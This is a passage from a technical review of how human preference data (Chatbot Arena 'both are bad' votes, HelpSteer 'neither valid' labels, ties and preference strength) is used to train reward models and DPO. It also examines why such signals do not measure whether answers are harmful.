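Here q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. The condition has the same form as the earlier one for a both-bad pair, but uses the voter's own standard instead of a fixed harm threshold. Suppose the answers score 1 and 0.4. A voter with r = 0.5 picks the first answer, but a voter with r = 1.2 rejects both. A voter with r = 0.5 could also reject both after reading more closely, spotting an error in the first answer and marking it down to 0.3. Chen and colleagues call a voter "pickier" in either case, because the vote doesn't show whether the voter had a higher threshold or gave a lower score.

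To find out whether voters had become pickier, they needed models that had not changed, so they kept only dated versions that vendors promise not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, and models whose weights are public and fixed. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They then measured how the votes on each pair changed from month to month, so the arrival of better models could not affect the result.

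| Outcome | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Voters became more likely to reject both answers from the same pairs of models. The share of "both bad" votes rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The share of votes for a winner fell by almost as much.

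When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start. The 95% interval allows a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction, while both-bad votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. The stronger model's share varied more in 2023, when it was at one point 9.4 points below its May level. Few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models.

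### Is it really the voters?

Voters could also reject the same models more often because prompts got harder, companies changed how they run the models, or the site changed. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation. The rise was 1.57 points a month after they allowed for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompt, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts alone. For models whose answers stayed about the same length, it was 1.16 points. Allowing for changes to the voting page gave anything from 1.03 to 2.61 points, depending on how finely they divided the period, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

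They also compared each voter's earlier and later votes, using the scrambled internet addresses in the log to identify people. Among 24,508 addresses that voted over at least a month, the both-bad share on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter test, limited to cases in which the same address judged the same two models more than a month apart, gave 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68 because only 11,642 votes qualified. So the rise can't come entirely from sceptics replacing early enthusiasts, although a whole household or office may share one address.

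Newcomers had become harsher too. Chen and colleagues compared the first recorded vote from each address by month of arrival. Each later month added 1.25 points to the chance of a both-bad vote on the same pair. Under the threshold rule, voters press "both are bad" whenever neither answer is good enough, but someone who dislikes both can still vote for the less bad one. If regular users had learned to press "both are bad" in such cases, the log would contain fewer wins and more rejections without any change in standards. A habit learned by voting on the site can't explain a first recorded vote, unless that person had voted before from another address.

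Harder prompts remain the most serious rival explanation. The log contains labels such as "complexity" and "problem solving" but no text, so people could have asked harder questions within each label. The stronger model's share of wins stayed flat, which gives some reason to doubt this. When Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2, GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games but only 53% on film recommendations. If Arena's prompts had shifted towards tasks like programming games, the stronger models should have won more often.

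Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that people judge a model against everything else they have used. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on Arena improved so much that an average model from the end of that period would be expected to score 78% against one from the start. Yet the both-bad share of all votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Anyone using that share to track how often models gave unacceptable answers would have seen no improvement.

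The data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the log doesn't show which other systems a person had used. Seeing a strong model in the previous vote did not make people harsher in the next one, so any such effect must build up slowly.

### Correcting for the drift

If voters' standards rise for all models together, models that haven't changed can be used to measure the rise. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise in both-bad votes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that rise from the model's own results. For example, if a model's both-bad share rises by 12 points in half a year and the share for pairs without it rises by 10, the corrected rise is 2 points.

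Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average change across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

The correction works for any drift that affects all the models equally, so its success is not evidence that the voters changed. The same subtraction would remove the effect of harder prompts if they hurt every model equally. The correction puts votes from different months on one scale, but the zero on that scale is whatever voters found acceptable in the starting month, so it does not supply a harm threshold.

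Chen and colleagues conclude that relative judgments are the safer basis for comparing models over time. A ranking loses part of that advantage if it counts both-bad votes as half-wins. Suppose the stronger of two models always takes two-thirds of the decisive votes, ties stay at 20%, and both-bad votes rise from 10% to 24%, about the increase seen in 2024. The stronger model still ranks higher, but its lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66, even though neither model has changed and the decisive votes split as before.

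### "Neither response is valid" in NVIDIA's data

Paid labellers with written instructions might apply a steadier standard than the public. NVIDIA let its labellers reject both answers in two datasets, first HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and later HelpSteer3-Preference, which used the same options. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged each pair, and they could choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that looking for a winner was pointless. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make labellers look closely at small differences.

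Before comparing the two answers, each labeller had already rated both from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other qualities. The data therefore recorded how good each answer was separately from which one was preferred, and would show when both were very poor even without the special button. Labellers still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which gives some reason to doubt that choosing between two equally bad answers is pointless. That figure covers good and bad pairs together, so it may be lower for the worst ones.

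The best available figure for how often labellers rejected both answers is imprecise. In HelpSteer2-Preference, fewer than 10% of pairs ended up with under three usable votes because labellers had rejected both answers or skipped the task. The share of pairs with at least one rejection may be higher than 10%, since a pair with five labellers could lose two votes and still have three. It may also be much lower, since the figure includes skipped tasks.

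Votes rejecting both answers don't reach the reward model in either dataset. HelpSteer2-Preference describes leaving out the individual votes, which would allow a pair to stay if enough other labellers had named a winner. HelpSteer3-Preference describes removing the whole pair if even one labeller rejected both answers, and presents this as the same procedure. The difference could be large. If each labeller independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a pair, the stricter rule would remove 14% of pairs with three labellers and 23% of pairs with five. Labellers tend to agree about terrible answers, so the real percentages would be lower, but a pair would still be more likely to be removed the more labellers it had.

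In every pair that survives the stricter rule, each labeller thought at least one answer was worth choosing, so a model trained to imitate the winners should see few worthless ones. But the reward model is never trained on the pairs people found worst, so it must extrapolate from better ones when it scores two terrible answers. Other researchers can't use the released preferences to check how well it extrapolates, because the filter removes these pairs before release.

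### A rejection is not a harm label

Rejections in HelpSteer3-Preference are rarely about harm because of NVIDIA's safety filter. Arena's voters can also reject answers for any reason, and refusals account for a noticeable share of their rejections. Chen and colleagues report the both-bad share with and without the conversations that are flagged in the log as containing a refusal. Their figures imply that people rejected both answers in roughly a quarter of the conversations with a refusal, compared with 16.6% of the others. Some of those refusals were probably needless, and voters had good reason to be annoyed by them. But a refusal is often the least harmful answer a model can give, so the number of both-bad votes can rise because a model gives safer answers.

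Few of the votes concern dangerous requests. Chiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 3% of requests on the site as unsafe. If that rate held for the later log, flagged requests could account for less than a fifth of both-bad votes, even if voters had rejected both answers every time. An innocent question can also get a harmful answer, such as bad advice about a medicine, but a voter who doesn't know the right answer won't spot the error.

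Both-bad votes also miss harmful answers that the voter wanted. On Arena, the person who writes the prompt judges the answers. Someone who asks how to secretly read a partner's messages and gets two working methods has no reason to call both bad, and will probably vote for the clearer one. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures helpfulness and overlooks safety, and they say safety may need a parallel system.

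A developer who treats the share of "both bad" votes as a harm rate could make a model more harmful while that share falls. Suppose 10 of every 100 prompts ask for help with something dangerous, two models refuse all 10, and the disappointed users reject both answers each time. If developers then train both models to comply, and users choose one of the two answers each time, the both-bad share falls by 10 percentage points and each model's harm rate rises by 10.

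## Formulas that give a tie its own probability

Counting a tie as half a win for each side forces three outcomes into a formula that allows only two. Better formulas extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict how often people will call a tie. Rao and Kupper published one in 1967 and Davidson another in 1970, and since 2024 several research groups have used them to train language models. Training with either formula can teach a model that two answers are close, but not whether they are acceptable.

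### Two ways to make room for a tie

Both formulas build on the original form of the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert writes as p_A / (p_A + p_B), where each answer's strength p is exp(r).

Rao and Kupper reasoned that people miss small differences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), a Cambridge group who retell the derivation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote their remark that a judge's "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect some gaps. Suppose a labeller perceives A's true lead, r_A − r_B, plus a random error. If the errors follow a logistic distribution and the labeller always names the answer that seems ahead, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Now suppose the labeller names a winner only when the perceived lead is larger than some threshold a, and otherwise calls a tie. A's chance of winning is then the Bradley–Terry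 probability for a lead that is smaller by a. Writing t for exp(a) gives

P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + t p_B)

P(B wins) = p_B / (p_B + t p_A)

P(tie) = (t² − 1) p_A p_B / ((p_A + t p_B)(p_B + t p_A))

The last line, the probability of a tie, is 1 minus the first two probabilities. If t = 1, the threshold is zero and so is the probability of a tie. A larger t means that labellers need a bigger gap between two answers before they choose one. Two equal answers tie with probability (t − 1)/(t + 1), which is a third for t = 2 and a half for t = 3.

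Davidson started from two properties that he wanted the probabilities to have. The first comes from a principle called Luce's choice axiom: offering a tie should not change the odds between A and B, so P(A wins) divided by P(B wins) must still equal p_A / p_B. The second is that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. Together with the requirement that the three probabilities add up to 1, these give

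P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + v√(p_A p_B))

P(tie) = v√(p_A p_B) / (p_A + p_B + v√(p_A p_B))

Here v is the expected number of ties per win by A when the answers are equal. With v = 0 there are no ties, and with v = 1 a third of equal pairs tie.

The choice of formula matters if a developer plans to discard ties. If Davidson's formula describes the labellers, the remaining votes follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, so discarding ties loses data but doesn't distort the scores. If Rao and Kupper's formula describes them, the remaining votes exaggerate the difference in scores. With t = 2, a true difference of 1 would look like 1.31.

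### Working through a lead of one point

The table compares the formulas when A's score leads by 1. It uses t = 2 and v = 1 so that both formulas give a tie a probability of one third when the scores are equal. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes on each score when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded outcome.

| Formula | A wins | Tie | B wins | Push apart if A wins | Pull together if they tie |
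|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | – | 26.9% | 0.269 | – |
| Rao–Kupper, t = 2 | 57.6% | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.424 | 0.421 |
| Davidson, v = 1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.340 | 0.160 |

A tie pulls the scores of A and B together, as in the loss that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. The pull equals A's chance of winning minus B's under Rao and Kupper's formula, and half that under Davidson's. It falls to zero when the scores are equal, because a tie is most likely then under both formulas.

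The two formulas differ more when the gap between scores is wide. For the two insults about a user's photo, which scored −1 and −4, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts a tie 6.6% of the time and Davidson's 17.5%. A tie on such a pair would surprise a developer using either formula, but considerably more with Rao and Kupper's.

### Why the formulas fix no harm level

Take the two pairs from the first section again, the acceptable answers about bleach and the unacceptable ones about reading a partner's messages.

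| Pair | p_A | p_B | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (2, 1) | 7.389 | 2.718 | 0.576, 0.269, 0.155 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| Unacceptable (−1, −2) | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.576, 0.269, 0.155 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |

The strengths differ by a factor of 20, but the probabilities are identical. This holds for every pair and for every value of t and v. Adding a constant c to both scores multiplies p_A and p_B by exp(c). In Rao and Kupper's formulas, this multiplies the numerator and denominator of each win probability by exp(c), and those of the tie probability by exp(2c), so the factors cancel. In Davidson's formula, √(p_A p_B) is also multiplied by exp(c), so every term has the same factor and it cancels again. The loss and its slopes also stay the same, so a tie between two harmful answers has exactly the same effect on training as a tie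 between two harmless ones.

Neither a larger dataset nor a better estimate of t or v would help, because t and v describe how often people call ties at a given gap. Labellers might call ties more often when both answers are bad, and the data would then contain a clue about level. But a developer who fitted a single t to all the pairs would mistake those extra ties for evidence of smaller gaps.

Rao and Kupper's formula depends only on the difference between the scores, not their level, which is a practical advantage for DPO. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), who adapt the formula in *TODO*, call this property "crucial". A formula that depended on the level would keep the term β × log Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice, so developers couldn't simply substitute it into DPO.

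Chen and colleagues instead work out how a tie should affect the language model. If people are equally likely to prefer either answer, the ideal DPO model keeps the two answers in the same ratio as the reference model did. Suppose the reference model gives the milder of two insults 30% of the time and the crueller one 50%, and a labeller calls them a tie. Training should then keep the ratio at 3 to 5, which a model could do whether it insulted users 80% of the time or 8%.

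### How much information a tie contains

Rao and Kupper argued that a model without ties "is not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class". Their formula can be used to calculate the loss in Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation determines an unknown number. With t = 2 and a lead of 1, each comparison provides 0.262 units of information about the lead if the developer keeps the ties, and 0.197 if the developer discards them. Keeping them is therefore about as useful as collecting a third more comparisons. The benefit approaches zero as the lead does, because a tie can't show which of two nearly equal answers is ahead. The calculation assumes that the developer knows t.

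Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, ask what happens if labellers have no tie button at all. They assume that people follow Rao and Kupper's formula, and that someone who would have called a tie picks a winner at random. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss then learns a lead that is too small, even with unlimited data:

Learned lead = d + log((2t + (1 + t²)exp(−d)) / (1 + t² + 2t exp(−d)))

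where d is the true lead. For d = 1, the learned lead is 0.90 if t = 2 and 0.58 if t = 5. The order of the answers never changes, so the error doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best of several answers. It matters more in reinforcement learning, which weighs differences in score against the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Smaller differences have much the same effect as a larger penalty.

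The result depends on labellers picking at random when they are forced to choose between tied answers. Rao and Kupper assume instead that a labeller who calls a tie still has a faint impression of which answer is better. If people follow that impression when forced to choose, their votes fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the error disappears. Real labellers probably follow a faint impression on some ties and pick at random on others. Anthropic's data contain pairs on which a forced choice must be close to arbitrary. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and one reply asks what kind of running they like while the other asks what kind of program they want. Ten reward models from an earlier study scored the chosen reply higher by an average of only 0.0027 points.

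### Where the ties came from

Three groups have tried these formulas on language models, but mostly without human-labelled ties. Liu and colleagues say that such data were too scarce and too expensive to collect, and Chen and colleagues give a similar reason. The table shows what each group used instead, and how often two equal answers would tie at the group's chosen value of t or v.

| Study | Source of the ties | Tie parameter | How the researchers set it | Ties between equal answers |
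|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Judgments by Llama 3 and Qwen2 | t = 5 | Best of three values in a small test | 67% |
| Chen and colleagues | Automatic scores | t = 3, v = 2 | Assumed that half of equal pairs tie | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 ratings, and votes on Chatbot Arena | t = 1.65 | Simulated losses, then tests of several values | 24% |

The three choices imply labellers who differ greatly in how readily they call ties, and none of the groups estimated the parameter from how often its own labellers did so. When t is below 2, as in the main version of TODO, Rao and Kupper's formula never makes a tie the most likely outcome, even for equal scores. That version can therefore learn from ties but would never predict one.

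Liu and colleagues set t to 5, which is especially hard to reconcile with their data. They used two language models to label whether the replies in each pair of Anthropic's dataset were "equally good". Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 (0.5%) as equally good and Qwen2 labelled 3,553 (2.2%). If t were 5, even a pair with a lead of 3 would tie 19% of the time.

The question's wording may also have excluded the ties that matter most for harm. Two replies that mock someone equally cruelly are a tie, but a language model could reasonably deny that they are "equally good". There may be many such pairs in the dataset, since auditors judged more than four in ten of the "harmless" winners to be harmful.

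### When doing nothing beats DPO

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on data with varying shares of tied pairs, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that used Rao and Kupper's formula. Llama 3 and Qwen2 took turns as labeller and judge. The judge preferred the model trained with the tie formula more often as the share of ties rose, and that model's win rate was well above 50% when every pair was a tie. Liu and colleagues conclude that ties improve the reward model.

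But DPO training normally starts with the model identical to its reference, so all the score differences are zero and so is the pull from a tie, as Guo and colleagues point out for their own loss. A model trained only on ties should therefore stay where it started. Ordinary DPO presumably trained on the same pairs with their original winners, which were close to arbitrary. The result for all-tied data probably shows that an untouched model was better than one trained on noise. This is a good argument against treating ties as wins, but the untouched model can't have learned anything about quality from the tied pairs.

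The judges could also answer "Neither" or "Both" when asked which response was more helpful, and they sometimes refused to evaluate offensive content. The win rate excluded all of these cases, so it does not measure how often both models gave unacceptable answers.

In a second experiment, which used no tied pairs, Liu and colleagues corrected the DPO loss for the shrinkage their theorem predicts, then trained a tiny model on Anthropic's original winners and losers. Its accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with the corrected loss at t = 5. All four test accuracies are whole multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test used only about 240 pairs. Each figure would then have a standard error of about 3 points, so part of the gain may be luck. With the larger model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decisive comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7% of those judged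 by Qwen2.

### Ties as a brake on training

Chen and colleagues constructed their ties so they could control how close the answers were. For translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst versions made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. For summaries, they trained a model with DPO on human comparisons, then relabelled one pair per prompt as a tie, the pair that model scored most closely.

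They then compared ordinary DPO with two variants, one for each tie formula. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, generally made the models worse. The variants avoided most of that damage. On Chinese–English translation, ordinary DPO had a BLEURT score of 67.1 with clear pairs only (leaving out one run that produced long, repetitive text) and 66.6 with the ties added. Both variants scored 67.1 with the ties. The variants also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of about 12 for Rao–Kupper and 15 for Davidson, against 29 for ordinary DPO.

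Staying close to the reference model is useful if the ties keep training from exploiting flaws in the score. A developer can also stay close by raising β, the strength of the drift penalty, but the published runs of ordinary DPO on this task stop at a divergence of 29 and don't overlap with the runs that use ties. The runs do overlap on French–English translation, and there the Rao–Kupper variant had no advantage. At a divergence of about 11, both methods scored 76.5 on BLEURT, but the Rao–Kupper translations were 20% longer than the human ones and scored 31.3 on BLEU, an older measure based on matching words, compared with 38.9 for ordinary DPO.

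The evidence for the variants is better on the summaries. At a divergence of 10 to 13, an automatic judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one in 63.7% of cases for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, 68.0% for the Rao–Kupper variant and 67.6% for the Davidson variant. With 256 test summaries, a gap of 4 points could easily be chance, but the variants were also ahead at several other levels of divergence. Ordinary DPO's best result at any level was 71.5%, which was as good as the Davidson variant's best and better than the Rao–Kupper variant's best of 68.0%.

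Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could distinguish ties from wins, using 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of new translations. This test bears more directly on Rao and Kupper's claim about wasted information. A model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. Its score differences on tied pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often scored one translation much higher than the other when BLEURT rated them almost equal. The Rao–Kupper variant correctly classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties, and its score differences on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 1.3.

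So ties gave information about the size of the gap that clear wins had not. This seems to conflict with Chatbot Arena data, where Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws slightly improved predictions of votes. But the ties in the translation experiment were close by construction, while Arena's draws almost certainly included votes that both answers were bad. Rao and Kupper's argument works only if the "no-preference class" consists of people who saw little difference.

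### TODO and the votes of real people

Guo and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They varied the share of ties from 0% to 30%, counting a pair as a tie if GPT-4 had given both answers the same overall rating. TODO usually did better than DPO, but most of its largest gain did not come from ties. On six general benchmarks, Mistral-7B averaged 66.2 after DPO and 71.0 after TODO when the data contained no ties. Making 20% of the pairs ties raised TODO's average only to 71.2. Without ties, TODO differs from DPO only in requiring the winner to lead by a fixed margin, so the margin must account for the gain. Llama 3-8B gained little from either the margin or the ties. It averaged 70.8 with DPO, 71.0 with TODO and no ties, and 71.1 with TODO and 30% ties, which was also its average before any preference training.

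The researchers also trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, so theirs is the only one of the three studies to use ties chosen by people in training. Raising the share of ties in the training data from zero to 17% increased TODO's accuracy on 1,500 test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. Rao and Kupper would have predicted this, but the standard error of each figure is about 1 point. The TODO results are also identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for a threshold of a = 0.1 instead of its usual 0.5. With a = 0.5, adding the ties raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

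It is also unclear what all of these voters meant. Guo and colleagues put the share of ties in the Arena data at 29.4% in one place and 17% in another, and they don't explain how they handled "both are bad" votes. If they counted those votes as ties, training pulled the scores of two rejected answers closer together, even when one was much worse than the other.

The only safety results come from RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better answer in each pair. The table gives scores in RewardBench's safety category after training on UltraFeedback.

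| Share of ties in training | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.7 |
| 10% | 73.6 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 79.3 |
| 20% | 78.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 75.5 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 74.4 |

Mistral shows no consistent trend. For Llama 3, safety scores under DPO were higher when the data had more ties, but TODO's score fell once ties made up more than a tenth of the data. Chance may explain much of this. Another possible reason is that GPT-4's overall rating combined helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well an answer expressed its confidence, but not harm. One of two answers with the same rating could be much more harmful than the other, and TODO would still have pushed their scores closer together. Even a clear improvement in this category would show only that a model had become better at picking the safer of two answers.

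## Using, weakening or discarding comparisons by preference strength

A developer who knows how strongly labellers preferred each winner can use that information with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by dropping weak preferences, giving them less weight, or changing how far the winner's score should lead. These methods all treat preference strength as a measure of the gap between two answers. That is a problem for harm data if labellers also say "slightly better" when they dislike both.

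### Keeping only clear preferences

The simplest method is to discard weak preferences, which gives each pair a weight w of either 1 or 0:

Loss = −w × log P(chosen wins)

If the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, a pair labelled "much better" (w = 1) adds 0.313 to the loss. A pair labelled "slightly better" (w = 0) adds nothing, even if every labeller agreed on the winner.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Meta's labellers could call an answer significantly, plainly, slightly or marginally better. Meta treated the two strongest labels as the same and discarded comparisons with the other two. Chen and colleagues, the Cambridge group that built tie formulas into DPO, quote the report on Alibaba's Qwen2, which describes a different approach. Qwen2's developers sampled several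 answers to each prompt, had a reward model pick the best and the worst, and trained on that pair.

Discarding close pairs can improve a model, since adding them generally made ordinary DPO worse in the Cambridge experiments. It is harder to show that discarding makes the labels more reliable, because removing disagreement automatically raises agreement between labellers, whether or not the remaining labels are correct. When Wang and colleagues removed outlying votes and badly divided pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more. It rose to 0.878 when they then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

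A cutoff on the score gap can also keep harmful pairs and discard harmless ones. Two insults with true scores of −1 and −4 would pass it, while two good answers scoring 2 and 1.9 would not. Qwen2's method does more to avoid harmful winners, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include an acceptable one. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of being harmful, both answers in an ordinary pair are harmful 36% of the time, but all answers in a set of eight are harmful only 1.7% of the time. In practice, harmful answers to the same prompt tend to occur together, so all eight would be harmful more often than this, and the reward model still has to score an acceptable answer highest.

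### Treating a label as a probability

Instead of discarding a weak preference, a developer can turn it into a probability z that answer A is better:

Loss = −z log P − (1 − z) log(1 − P)

P is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. Setting z = 1 gives the ordinary loss for a win by A. Setting z = ½ gives the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for ties in 2017, and values between ½ and 1 can represent a slight preference for A.

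The slope of this loss with respect to A's lead is P − z. The slope is negative when P is below z and positive when P is above it, so the loss is lowest where P = z. The lead at that point is

Best lead = log(z / (1 − z))

With a label of z for A, the loss is lowest when A's score leads B's by log(z/(1 − z)). For a tie, z = 0.5 and this lead is log 1 = 0, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. For z = 0.75, it is log 3, or about 1.10. If A already leads by 3, a label of 0.75 therefore moves the scores closer together, with a gradient of about 0.20 in size on each, even though A was the preferred answer. For an outright win, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

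Liu and colleagues suggest choosing z by telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Their main assumption is that labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, labellers with a tie button could choose A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, which averages 0.8 when a tie counts as 0.5. Under this assumption, finer labels and binary labels would lead to the same scores if data were unlimited. With limited data, finer labels are less noisy, so a model is less likely to fit chance variation. Finer labels therefore improve the estimate of the gap between two answers, but they don't show whether either answer is acceptable.

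The 75% guideline also mixes up the size of a gap with the number of people who notice it. If two replies contain the same insult and one adds a mild swear word, nearly everyone might prefer the other reply, but only slightly. "Slightly better" would be the natural label, but it would be wrong under the guideline. Liu and colleagues say that their method, unlike Rao and Kupper's formula, has no extra parameter to tune, but someone must still choose a number for "slightly better". The suggested guideline uses 0.75, while their experiments used 0.8, which raises the best lead from 1.10 to 1.39.

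### Do the extra labels help?

Liu and colleagues tested their method on labels simulated by a large reward model, so the labels were right on average by construction. They trained two small reward models and evaluated them on RewardBench. With binary labels, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model picked the better answer 76.7% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 80.2% with three possible labels and 81.0% with five. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with three labels and stayed there with five. On unused pairs from the training dataset, the gains were less than half a percentage point.

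A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. The table shows how often the models picked the better answer.

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
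| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Replacing up to three-quarters of the wins with ties slightly improved accuracy on the same dataset. On RewardBench, the best share to replace was 75% for Llama and 25% for Gemma, so the results showed no consistent pattern. Training only on ties failed because a model can satisfy every label by giving all answers the same score.

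Ties had a larger effect on the models' confidence. Liu and colleagues used the loss above to compare each model's predictions with the simulated labeller's probabilities. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a loss of 0.693. Gemma's loss fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties, and Llama's fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Without ties, both models usually picked the right answer but greatly overstated the probability that the labeller would prefer it. This fits the Cambridge translation experiment, in which models learned from ties how large the gaps between translations were.

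*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) found no consistent benefit from half-labels when training models to predict what happens next in small puzzles and mazes. A simulated labeller compared two predictions and preferred the one closer to the truth, calling a tie when both had the same error. The researchers tried two ways of choosing which predictions to compare, each with ties left out and with ties included as half-labels.

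The largest difference was in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Including ties cut the average error from 0.115 to 0.086 under one way of choosing pairs, but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 under the other. Most differences across the three environments were within the margin of error. Some ties may have had no effect, because the model already gives equal probability to identical predictions. The test is weak evidence about human votes on harm, but it shows that including ties doesn't always help.

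### Margins and weights

Another way to use preference strength is to require a larger lead for a stronger preference. Wang and colleagues credit this margin loss to the 2023 paper on Meta's Llama 2 models. It subtracts a margin m from the winner's lead:

Loss = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the margin m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.313 to 2.127. If the margin is constant, the loss is the same as the one Rao and Kupper's formula gives for a win.

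Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss by m:

Loss = m × log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. With a lead of 1, such a pair has a loss of 0.940. Strong preferences can therefore outweigh a larger number of weak ones. If two people call B slightly better and one calls A much better, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, although most people preferred B.

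The table compares the methods when the winner leads by 1. The push is how strongly one training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's.

| Method | Loss, "slightly better" | Push | Loss, "much better" | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Discard slight preferences | 0 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Probabilities of 0.75 and 1 | 0.563 | 0.019 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
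| Margins of 1 and 3 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.940 | 0.807 |

The methods treat slight preferences very differently. A probability of 0.75 almost stops training at this lead, while a margin of 1 makes training widen the lead more strongly than the ordinary loss would. But none of the methods moves the midpoint of the pair's scores, so the scores still have no zero point.

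Wang and colleagues trained one reward model with each loss on the same 6,766 pairs, starting from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the models' RewardBench scores, except for the category of easy chat comparisons, where all three scored between 97 and 98.

| Loss | Overall | Hard chat comparisons | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
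| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Strength-weighted | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The strength-weighted loss did best overall. The margin loss did best on safety, which tests whether a model scores refusing an unsafe request above complying with it. That gain can't come from learning how much worse one harmful answer is than another, because HelpSteer2's developers excluded unsafe content from the data. The gain may also be unstable, since the ordinary, margin and weighted losses scored 93.7, 94.0 and 94.3 on safety when the reward models started from one already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

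The choice of loss mattered even less when Wang and colleagues used the three losses to train language models with DPO. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of about 3 points.

### Strong preferences can reveal a good winner

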